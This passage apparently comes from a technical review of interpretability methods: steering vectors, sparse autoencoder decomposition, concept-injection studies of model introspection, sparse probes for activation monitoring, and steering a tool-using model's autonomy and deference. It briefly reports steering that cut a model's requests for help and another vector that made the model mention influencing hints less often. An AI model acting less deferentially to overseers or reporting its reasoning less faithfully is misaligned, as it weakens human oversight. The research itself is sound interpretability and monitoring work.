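The checks may fail only because people pick the wrong kind of direction. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds on a number puzzle. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer from scratch to write out its search for a solution, including any backtracking. For example, the model might have to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. It can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75, but if it starts by multiplying 6 by 75, it has to backtrack. The model's small size made it practical to test many layers, components and positions.

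Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the search. The researchers then steered with probe directions, difference-in-means directions, and vectors optimised directly to make a correct final answer more likely. None consistently improved the results. In the main test on attention heads, with 256 new problems, the best difference-in-means setting fixed five answers and broke four, and the best optimised vector fixed five and broke three. Steering all 22 heads with probe directions fixed three and broke seven. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

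It isn't very surprising that the probe directions failed. Near the end of a search, a probe can succeed by detecting whether the model has reached the target number, and adding that signal to a failed search can't supply the missing arithmetic. The optimised vectors are a better test, because the researchers trained them for control rather than detection. Their failure suggests that adding a fixed vector can't improve performance on this task much, though 256 problems are too few to rule out an improvement of a percentage point or two.

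The result may not carry over to large language models. The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained improved mathematical reasoning, although one of them worked mostly by making the model start with a better word. A vector may be able to trigger a useful habit even if no vector can make an arbitrary line of reasoning correct. Other concepts can be readable but only partly steerable. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found that readable empathy directions shifted automated empathy scores at most partly, even when applied at every layer.

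### Finding out what a vector contains

A vector can pass all these checks and still have side effects if it mixes several concepts. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that it can be badly misleading to look for these concepts by passing the vector through a sparse autoencoder and reading the descriptions of the active features. Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

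An SAE learns from ordinary activations. A steering vector has a much smaller norm than those, so the constant bias in the SAE's encoder mostly determines which features activate. The two most active features for the corrigibility vector had activations of 95.0 and 36.3. When Mayne and colleagues put in a vector of zeros, the same two features were the most active, at 89.1 and 35.9, so someone reading the feature descriptions would have learned almost nothing about corrigibility.

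Making the vector longer doesn't solve this, because scaling can't restore a component that subtraction removed. Suppose nearly every activation contributes −86 to some feature, and the SAE has learned a bias of +86 to cancel it. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the two −86s cancel, and the remaining +86 bias makes the feature appear strongly active.

The other problem is that SAE feature activations are never negative, while a steering vector can work by reducing features. Of the features active on either side of the corrigibility data, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, and the SAE tends to give these an activation of zero when it is applied to the vector. It can also activate the wrong feature. One feature was active mainly on negative prompts, so the vector pointed away from it. A second feature pointed in nearly the opposite direction to the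 first (cosine −0.82), so the vector activated it, even though it rarely fired on either kind of prompt.

Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the feature values. Both inputs are then ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative, but each decomposition introduces SAE error. They left testing this to future work.

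Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead train a new SAE with only 16 features on differences between activations. They compute these differences by matching each activation from a positive dataset with the most similar one from a negative dataset and subtracting the two. The SAE is then applied to the same kind of vector it was trained on. Negative components are also less of a problem, because the SAE can learn a decrease in some property as its own direction.

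To name a feature, Hiramatsu and colleagues steer the model with the feature's direction and ask a language model what changed in the replies. Other automated judges then discard features that are irrelevant, redundant or poorly described. The researchers tested medical and safety data on two models at two layers each, giving eight settings. For each vector, they described the main concept it introduced into each of 128 replies and measured how similar those descriptions were. In seven settings, average similarity was 0.14 to 0.24 for the difference-in-means vector and 0.29 to 0.55 for the features. In the eighth, the difference-in-means vector scored higher (0.50 against 0.44) because it happened to be almost entirely about cyberattacks.

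Some of the improvement comes from discarding the bad features. Applying the same filter to randomly chosen activation differences also raised consistency, though the SAE still did better in most settings. The method did show that the vector for unsafe replies included components that promote refusal, which was not apparent from the vector's label. But the names depend on steered replies to ten general instructions, so a side effect that appears only on unusual prompts could easily go unnoticed.

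## How does a model detect a concept injected into it?

Researchers can also use a steering vector to test whether a model reports changes to its own activations, since they know what they added. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) added concept vectors to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, reported a thought and named the right concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) then looked for the components behind this behaviour in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers.

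### Detecting a concept and naming it

Macar and colleagues made a vector for each of 500 concepts. For example, the vector for garlic is the residual stream at the last token of "Tell me about garlic" minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They told the model that a researcher would inject a thought on half of the trials, added a vector at layer 37 with a strength of 4, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A second language model judged the replies.

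The experiments measured detection, false alarms and identification separately. The detection rate is the share of injected trials on which the model reports a thought, and the false alarm rate is the same share on trials without an injection. The identification test began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, then checked whether the model went on to name the right concept. Naming can be easy, because a "bread" vector added late in the network may raise the logit of "bread" directly. Detection needs a different explanation, because a "bread" vector has no obvious connection to the answer "yes".

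On average, the model detected 38.2% of injections, with no false alarms. Detection rates ranged from 100% for garlic to zero for silk. The trials were numbered from 1 to 10, and calling one "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples. The base version of Gemma, before any chat training, reported a thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not a concept had been injected. In OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from those without first appeared after preference optimisation.

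### Is there a single "yes" direction?

One mundane explanation is that some concept vectors lie along a direction that makes the model say "yes". To test this, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. They took the mean vector of the first group minus the mean vector of the second as a direction $d$, then split every concept vector into its part along $d$ and the remainder.

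Detection depends on the part of the concept vector along $d$, and almost as much on the rest of the vector. For the often-detected concepts, replacing the part along $d$ with that of a concept from the other group cut detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping that part and replacing the rest cut it to 44.4%. If only $d$ mattered, the first swap would have cut detection to about 8.8%, the other group's rate, and the second would have changed nothing.

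They also injected the difference between two concept vectors, $v_A - v_B$, and then its opposite, $v_B - v_A$. Both vectors triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs of often-detected concepts and in 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones. A linear score $w^\top v$ would not predict this, because it has opposite signs for the two vectors and so could push the model towards "yes" for at most one of them.

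This rules out a single linear direction, but injections could still make the model say "yes" more often through a nonlinear mechanism. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the same model. Injecting concepts never changed a correct "no" into a "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions, and the model never reported a thought in 150 trials with random vectors of the same relative strength.

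### Evidence carriers and gates

To find the components responsible for detection, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of each later MLP block and attention layer with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP block in layer 45 reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. That block was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its output from an injected run into an ordinary one.

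They then used transcoders to split the MLP blocks into features, ranked the features by how strongly each directly favoured "No" over "Yes" in the output, and called the top 200 "gates". The highest-ranked gate, in layer 45, normally fires on text that comes just before an emphatic "no". In the experiment, it is most active when nothing is injected, and its activity falls as the injected vector gets stronger in either direction.

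A single feature can't produce this pattern directly from the vector. It computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, so its activity along a line can only rise or only fall. With two earlier features it becomes possible. Let $x$ be the injection strength, with negative values for the reversed vector, and let

$$c_+ = \max(0, x), \qquad c_- = \max(0, -x), \qquad g = \max(0,\; 10 - 3c_+ - 3c_-).$$

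The gate $g$ is 10 without an injection and 4 at both $x = 2$ and $x = -2$. In Gemma, the features that correspond to $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the "evidence carriers", which are most common in the layers just after the injection. Each carrier becomes more active as the injected vector gets stronger, and this suppresses the gates. Some carriers match the concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others fire on interjections and informal transitions. Since different carriers respond to different directions, very different concepts can suppress the same gates. This would also explain why opposite vectors can both trigger detection.

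The table shows two tests of each group of features. In the reset test, Macar and colleagues injected a concept but set the features to the values they have without an injection. In the transfer test, they copied the features' values from a run with an injection into a run without one.

| Features | Detection after reset | Highest detection after transfer | Identification after reset |
|---|---|---|---|
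| 200 gates | 39.5% → 10.1% | 25.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | about 10.5% | 57.7% → 38.3% |
| 200 features that most favour "Yes" | little change | near zero | not reported |

The gates were chosen because they favour "No", so restoring them was bound to reduce detection somewhat. But the researchers chose the "Yes" features in the same way, and those had almost no effect. The model seems to report a thought mainly because the injection weakens a default "no", not because it strengthens a "yes". The gates explain only part of this, since transferring their values produced 25.1% detection, compared with 39.5% for a full injection.

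The evidence for the carriers is weaker. The 441,000 carriers are about 7% of the transcoder features in the layers after the injection, and one of the criteria for choosing them was any nonzero correlation with detection. Resetting so many features undoes much of what the injection did, so a drop in detection isn't surprising. A more specific test measured how resetting the top gate's carriers affected that gate. At an injection strength of 4, resetting them roughly doubled the gate's activity, and resetting only the top 5% of them had a substantial effect.

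However, the same thing happened with "monuments", which the model never detected. The top gate's activity correlated much more strongly with the strength of the injection (−0.85) than with detection (−0.23).

### Two readings of one vector

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector, added at layer 29 on every trial, to make the model report injections more accurately. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. To find out what the vector contained, they compared it with the directions of sparse autoencoder features, and the best matches were features for function words and delimiters. The logit lens instead showed a "YES" direction, most prominently in layers 33 to 36.

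The two methods measure different things. The comparison with SAE features finds those that the vector changes most, even if they hardly affect the answer. The logit lens finds directions with a strong effect on particular output tokens, even if the vector changes them only slightly. (The encoder bias that misled the SAE readings described by Mayne and colleagues can't explain the mismatch, because Macar and colleagues compared directions and didn't run the vector through the encoder.)

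Steering attribution combines the two quantities by multiplying a feature's response to the vector by its influence on the target. Let $\alpha$ be the steering strength, $z_i$ the activation of feature $i$, and $M$ the target, such as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dM}{d\alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \alpha} + \text{error term},$$

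where the sum covers all the residual stream features at one layer, and the error term covers what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose one feature rises by 10 for each unit of strength but has no influence on $M$, while another rises by only 0.5 but adds 4 to $M$ for each unit of activation. The first contributes 0 and the second contributes 2. A ranking by response alone would put them in the wrong order.

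Both derivatives change with the steering strength, so the method adds up their product from zero to full strength:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{M(\alpha) - M(0)} \int_0^\alpha \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial a}\; da.$$

Cheng and colleagues averaged gradients over several strengths for the same reason when they traced refusal vectors. Here the result is a graph of dictionary features. Each edge's weight includes a third derivative, which measures how much the earlier feature changes the later one.

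In the graph for "bread", food features and some general-purpose features at layer 37 lead through evidence carriers to the top gate in layer 45. This agrees with the reset tests, although both methods rely on the same transcoders, so errors in the transcoders would affect both. When the trained vector is also present, the top gate is suppressed and more of the effect passes through layers 58 to 61. Macar and colleagues found this for all 28 concepts they tested, so the trained vector seems to bypass the gate.

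It did not make the model better at describing itself in general. On one set of benchmark questions, the model's answers became about half as long. When a hint had changed its answer, the model mentioned the hint 21.5% of the time, down from 37.5%.

### What each method added

Concept vectors alone would have given a plausible but incomplete explanation. The direction $d$ raises the logits of "facts" and "knowledge" and lowers those of "confused" and "ambiguous", which suggests that the model detects concepts that have a confident, factual character. But projection onto $d$ explains only 31% of the variance in detection rates between concepts. A linear regression on the whole vectors explains 44%, and one on later transcoder features explains 62%. The vectors also do not reveal the default "no" that the model has to overcome.

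The circuit analysis in turn depended on the vectors, which gave the researchers a cause they could strengthen, weaken or reverse. Removing another concept direction, the one for refusal, from the model revealed an effect that the gates had not. At a strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The top gate still behaved as before, so that gate isn't simply part of the refusal mechanism.

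Macar and colleagues did not work out how preference optimisation produces the gates or what attention contributes. Identification depends largely on other, later components, which they traced in less detail. They studied the circuit in only one model family, mainly because few open models have suitable transcoders.

### What later studies dispute

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that transcoders only approximate a model and that a language model is an unreliable judge. They injected a concept at one of ten token positions, asked the model to choose the position or "none", and scored only the first token of its answer. In Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, a group of 32 attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two later heads influenced which position it chose.

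Macar and colleagues had found that no individual attention head or layer was critical. This is compatible with Zou and colleagues' result, because Macar and colleagues examined heads and layers one at a time and could have missed a group of heads in several layers. Zou and colleagues' task also requires the model to carry a location from one token to another, which only attention can do. Zou and colleagues did not study the MLP blocks, and they chose the heads using only concepts that the models located accurately, so neither study explains the whole mechanism.

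Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, dispute the word "introspection". They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, those two models and Gemma-3-27B failed to distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. The models may therefore detect that something is unusual without detecting that someone changed their activations. The carriers and gates fit this interpretation well, and Macar and colleagues describe the circuit as anomaly detection. Researchers could next test whether the obsession prompt suppresses the same gates.

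*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) likewise argues that models can detect an anomaly without reliable access to its content. This agrees with the finding that detection and identification use largely separate components.

Detection also varies with the accompanying image and the wording of the prompt. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B an image along with the question. The model detected 44.7% of injections with a plain grey image but only 15.3% with a picture of an unrelated object. After one rewording of the prompt, it reported injected thoughts for 93% of pictures even though nothing had been injected. Four other vision models named the injected concept no more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind.

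A model that rarely reports injected concepts may still have information about them. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of the conversation. The model denied the injection, but the logit lens showed a detection signal in the middle layers that weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

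Nobody knows whether the circuit would help a model report its natural internal states. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report the activation of one of their own neurons. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on normal text, but many did not change when the researchers altered the activation, so the models must have been inferring it from context. Training on altered activations fixed most of this. In the retrained models, the attention heads that mattered for reporting altered activations only partly overlapped with those that mattered for natural ones. If the same is true of Gemma, a circuit found by injecting concepts would explain only part of how the model reports its natural states.

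## Do dictionary features make better probes?

So far, dictionary features have served to explain directions found in raw activations, but a probe can also take the features as its inputs. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, one for each entry of the residual stream, and the entries have no clear meaning. A sparse probe on dictionary features might have 16 weights, each attached to a feature with a description, so a reader could see whether a toxicity probe relies mostly on swear words. With so few weights, the probe should also overfit less. If the dictionary already contains a feature for the concept, a handful of labelled examples might be enough to find it.

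### Building a sparse probe

The largest test of this idea comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They run the model on labelled texts, save the residual stream at the last token, and pass it through an SAE's encoder to get the feature activations $z$. For each feature $i$, they compute the difference between its average activation on the two classes,

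$$d_i = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[z_i \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid y = 0]\,\bigr|,$$

and keep the $k$ features with the largest differences. They then train a logistic regression on those features, with an L1 penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, point out that the selection step can favor noisy features because features have different scales. Suppose one feature averages 50 on toxic texts and 45 on harmless ones but varies by 20 within each group, while another is always 1 on toxic texts and 0 on harmless ones. The first ranks higher because its averages differ by 5 rather than 1, even though the second separates the groups perfectly. Correcting for scale helps when $k$ is below about 32 and matters less for larger $k$.

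### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page, a sentence is grammatical or an athlete plays basketball. They compared SAE probes with five methods that use the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Most experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used three dictionary sizes, from 16,000 to about a million features, with $k$ set to 16 or 128.

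With that many SAE probes, the best one on the test data will often look good by luck. To avoid this, the researchers used a test they call the "quiver of arrows". From a set of methods, they picked the one with the best AUC (called AUROC in earlier sections) on validation data, then measured its AUC on test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes in the set. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Adding the SAE probe to the set lowers the final result from 0.89 to 0.87, because the SAE probe has the better validation score and gets picked.

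| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 examples, balanced classes | Picked on 14 of 113 tasks, slightly lower average AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | No improvement over logistic regression |
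| Shifted inputs | 8 tasks with translated, reworded or harder test prompts | Often worse than logistic regression |

The last two rows compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data in those conditions don't resemble the test data.

The result in the standard condition is the least surprising, since 1,024 examples are plenty for an ordinary probe. A ready-made set of concepts should have helped most when data was scarce. The researchers picked SAE probes more often in that condition, but partly because many methods had perfect validation scores and ties were broken in favour of SAE probes. SAE probes also had lower average test scores than logistic regression in direct comparisons, so the quiver results are probably not due only to the fact that adding six SAE probes creates six more chances to pick a lucky validation score. The results in Llama-3.1-8B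 were similar, apart from a few tasks where SAE probes did well. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

A feature with an accurate description can still fail on shifted inputs. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a feature described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. They also asked a language model to rank each probe's eight features by relevance, and removed the ones that seemed irrelevant. This improved the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and did not help on a third, so irrelevant features explain only a small part of the loss. On the living-room task, the feature ranked last, described as responding to laboratory equipment, did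 best on the French prompts.

### Using every token

Some earlier studies found an advantage for SAE probes. Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage on a synthetic dataset about bioweapons, using max-pooling, which takes each feature's maximum activation over all the tokens in a prompt. This works well for features. If a slur appears early in a long text, the slur feature may be zero at the last token, but its maximum still shows that the slur occurred. Max-pooling makes much less sense for raw activations, because a concept is usually spread over many entries and the maximum of any one entry is weak evidence that the concept is present.

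Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling on a random sample of their datasets. SAE probes had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when they read only the last token. With max-pooling, they beat last-token baselines on 19.6%. But the baselines still had access to only one token, so the researchers added a probe that learns which tokens to read:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v^\top h_t), \qquad a = \mathrm{softmax}_t(q^\top h_t).$$

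The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the probe reads from it. Adding this baseline to the set of available methods lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%. So more than half of the apparent gain came from comparing a method that reads the whole prompt with methods that read one token.

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a more favourable study from OpenAI, has the same issue. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on a version of ChatGPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and sentiment. Max-pooled SAE probes generally outperformed last-token probes on raw activations, except on sentiment when training data was scarce, but the study did not include a probe that learns which tokens to read. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the last token already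 contains most of the sentiment information, which would fit Tigges and colleagues' finding that models store summaries of sentiment at particular tokens.

They also tried adding a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contains violence, then training an ordinary probe on the last token. This probe matched the SAE probes when training data was plentiful, and it needed fewer examples to work well. It requires extra computation for every passage, so SAE probes may still be attractive for a monitor that has to use little compute. However, SAE probes trained on English passages generalised poorly to other languages, much like the living-room feature.

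Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar negative results in 2025. Tillman and Mossing summarise them as finding little or no benefit from SAE-based classifiers without max-pooling, and worse performance on data unlike the training data.

Pooling doesn't explain every disagreement. Gallifant and colleagues reported good results with pooled features that they converted to ones and zeros, but the same conversion made Kantamneni and colleagues' probes worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that these studies also differ in their classifiers, features and baselines, so their results need not conflict.

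### Is the dictionary the problem?

There is a theoretical reason to think that a good dictionary could beat a linear probe. Suppose three concepts share two dimensions, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, and concept strengths are never negative. Consider four texts:

| Concepts present | Activation |
|---|---|
| Concept 2 at strength 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Concept 3 at strength 1 | (−0.5, −0.87) |
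| Concept 1 at strength 1, concept 2 at strength 3 | (−0.5, 2.6) |
| Concept 1 at strength 1, concept 3 at strength 3 | (−0.5, −2.6) |

The two activations without concept 1 lie on the line between the two with it, so no linear probe for concept 1 can classify all four correctly. A method that uses the three directions and the fact that at most two concepts are present at once can calculate the strengths exactly.

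Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, make this argument in general. By their estimate, if a model has a million concepts and 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. So why don't SAEs win? One suspect is the encoder, which has to compute the features in a single step. The alternative is to solve a separate optimisation problem for each activation,

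$$\min_z\; \tfrac12 \lVert h - Wz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the dictionary directions. On artificial data, this recovered the concepts almost perfectly when the researchers supplied the true dictionary, even for combinations of concepts that had not occurred together in training. It didn't rescue the dictionaries that SAEs had learned, because many of their directions were simply wrong.

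The results on real models are encouraging but limited. Solving the problem separately for each input, with a dictionary learned by an older method, outperformed probes on raw activations in Pythia-70M, a very small model. In Gemma-2-2B, it outperformed SAEs on all eight datasets.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) also uses artificial activations with known features. Ordinary linear probes detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Overlap between concepts evidently did not seriously hinder the linear probes in this benchmark. A probe learns each feature's direction from labels, while an SAE is trained without them.

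In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ask whether a learned dictionary is necessary, using the same 113 tasks to compare transcoder features with the model's own MLP neurons. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. When each probe had one input, neurons had a higher average AUC in all eight models, by roughly 0.01 to 0.07. The best layer for each task was chosen using test data, which inflates the scores of both methods. One reason the results are similar is that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. These copies account for about half or more of the feature activations in the later layers of most of the transcoders examined. The comparison doesn't cover SAEs on the residual stream, but it weakens the case for training a dictionary just to get a sparse probe.

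Transcoders did outperform neurons at detecting particular word pairs, such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the right pair for 75.6% of 1,500 pairs. For neurons, the figure was zero, although probes on neurons still reached an average AUC of 0.988. The neurons could distinguish the texts in the dataset without responding specifically to the word pair, so a sparse probe can be very accurate even when none of its inputs represents the concept.

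### Do named inputs reveal anything new?

SAE probes might be worth using even if they are slightly less accurate, because their features can expose problems in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found several such cases. In a task to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's, one feature had an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Another feature scored at least 0.988 on each of three news-topic tasks, apparently because it responded to the length of the text.

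They then checked whether they could have found these problems without an SAE. They ran the ordinary logistic regression probe for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and listed the tokens with the highest scores, which were mostly punctuation too. Anyone who trains a probe could do this with little effort. The same check would probably also have shown that the toxicity probe Palit and colleagues studied responds strongly to slurs.

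Features showed their clearest advantage on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature fired on some ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labels as grammatical, such as "He will can go". Ordinary logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences. Three language models then judged 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with the dataset's label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the feature matched the majority judgement considerably more often than logistic regression did, probably because logistic regression had learned some of the labelling mistakes, while the SAE was trained without the labels. A feature can therefore be useful for checking labels, though this one was still chosen using them.

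Features also have the more general advantage that a sparse probe shows each of its cues separately. Ranking texts by a probe's score shows what the whole probe responds to, and one strong cue can hide the others. Public databases also describe many features. But one feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was described as relating to the names of researchers and scientific authors. Someone reading only the descriptions might have discarded it as irrelevant.

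### Steering with features

A similar debate took place about steering. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models towards them, found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this was partly due to how the features were chosen and labelled. When they used labelled data for both steps, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights. The dictionary therefore contained useful directions that the original procedure had missed. But an ordinary steering vector also requires labelled data, so this approach gives up much of the appeal of an unsupervised dictionary.

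Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that choosing features by the difference in their average activations, as sparse probes do, does not always pick the best features for steering. When they kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random lower-ranked ones, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100. This may be because SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, some of which rank low. Adding features similar to the highest-ranked ones usually helped. On sentiment in Llama-2-7B, it raised the success rate from 59.7% to 62.7%, compared with 45.0% for an ordinary difference-in-means vector and 47.6% for a probe direction. In Gemma-2-2B the advantage was smaller, and the difference-in-means vector remained slightly ahead on one of the three tasks.

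### Turning a sparse probe into a steering vector

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, combines probing and steering. Yap trained SAEs on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B and collected pairs of prompts designed to bring out more or less of five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. For each trait, a linear probe on the SAE features learns a vector of weights $w$. The SAE's decoder then turns these weights into a direction in the residual stream:

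$$v = W_{\text{dec}}\, w = \sum_i w_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. For example, weights of 2 and −1 on two features give $2d_1 - d_2$. Because the method never passes a steering vector through the encoder, it avoids the misleading readings that Mayne and colleagues found.

Yap tested the vectors on 50 tasks in which the model could run code, search the web, use files or ask the user for help. The autonomy vector reduced requests for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The effect was large, about one standard deviation.

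The five vectors did not control five separate traits. All of them made the model ask for help less often, including the deference vector. Yap concludes that they mostly act on one shared tendency to act independently. The vectors themselves are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.09, so the shared axis is a pattern in behaviour and not a direction in activation space. (Most of the vectors come from different layers, which makes their cosines hard to interpret.)

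The evidence for a single axis is weaker than it looks, though. Yap's measures of autonomy and deference both depend only on whether the model asked for help, so when one rises, the other must fall. A run with no tool calls also counts as autonomous. The risk and persistence vectors had the largest effects on this measure, but they mostly stopped the model from using tools. With the risk vector, 70% of tasks involved no tool calls, up from 38% without steering. The number of tool calls other than requests for help is a better measure, and the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors all clearly raised it. This supports a shared tendency for three of the traits but not for all five.

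The risk vector is another example of a direction that is easy to read but hard to steer with. Its probe explained 79.5% of the variance in the labels, and the tool-use probe, which used the same SAE, explained 79.2%. The tool-use vector made the model search the web far more often, but the risk vector produced no new behaviour.

It is unclear what the SAE contributed to these results, because Yap did not compare the vectors with simple difference-in-means vectors from the same prompts. Only 48 of the SAE's 16,384 features account for half of the autonomy vector's squared length. That is few enough to inspect by hand, but Yap did not examine which texts activate them, so the main benefit of working with features remains untested here.

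### When one direction dominates the activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a problem that affects the features themselves. Many language models produce enormous values in a few entries of the residual stream at certain tokens. As a result, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations, which makes SAEs look better than they are. Suppose one direction holds 99% of the variance. An SAE that reproduces it perfectly but misses a third of everything else still explains 99.67% of the total. In general, if the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost exactly, then

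$$\text{error outside that direction} \approx \frac{\text{total error}}{1 - w_1}.$$

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

An SAE can also build the dominant direction in many different ways. To produce $(1.2, 0)$, it could use one feature along $(1, 0)$, or it could add $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, whose second entries cancel. Removing one of that pair leaves an error of 0.8 in the second entry, unrelated to any concept. Such features therefore look very important in ablation experiments, although another training run would produce different ones. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

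The remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 features recurred between runs before this change, and 73% to 99.5% did afterward.

This doesn't explain why SAE probes do poorly. The correction changed average accuracy on four sparse probing tasks by less than one percentage point in every model, and Gemma-2-9B, the main model in the 113-dataset study, was barely affected to begin with. Sparse probes are probably protected because they select features by how they differ between the two classes, not by how much damage their removal causes.

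The correction matters more for interventions. Delisle and Tan chose features by ablation and tried to use them to switch Pythia-1.4B's preference between "is" and "are". The original ranking never worked, but excluding features that partly aligned with the dominant direction raised the success rate to 31.9%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same exclusion raised it only from zero to 4.2%, so unstable rankings were not the only problem.

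## How is an algorithm matched to parts of a network?

Probes, steering vectors and dictionary features all start from a network's activations. A researcher can also start from a simple algorithm that the network might implement, and look for the part of the network that corresponds to each variable. The match is good if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing its counterpart in the network. If this holds for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

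### Setting the carry to zero

Suppose a model correctly answers questions such as 17 + 25. It might add column by column, the way children learn to at school. For two numbers with tens digits $a_1, b_1$ and ones digits $a_0, b_0$, that algorithm computes a carry $C$, a ones digit $S_0$ and a tens digit $S_1$:

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_0 + b_0 \ge 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad S_0 = (a_0 + b_0) \bmod 10, \qquad S_1 = a_1 + b_1 + C.$$

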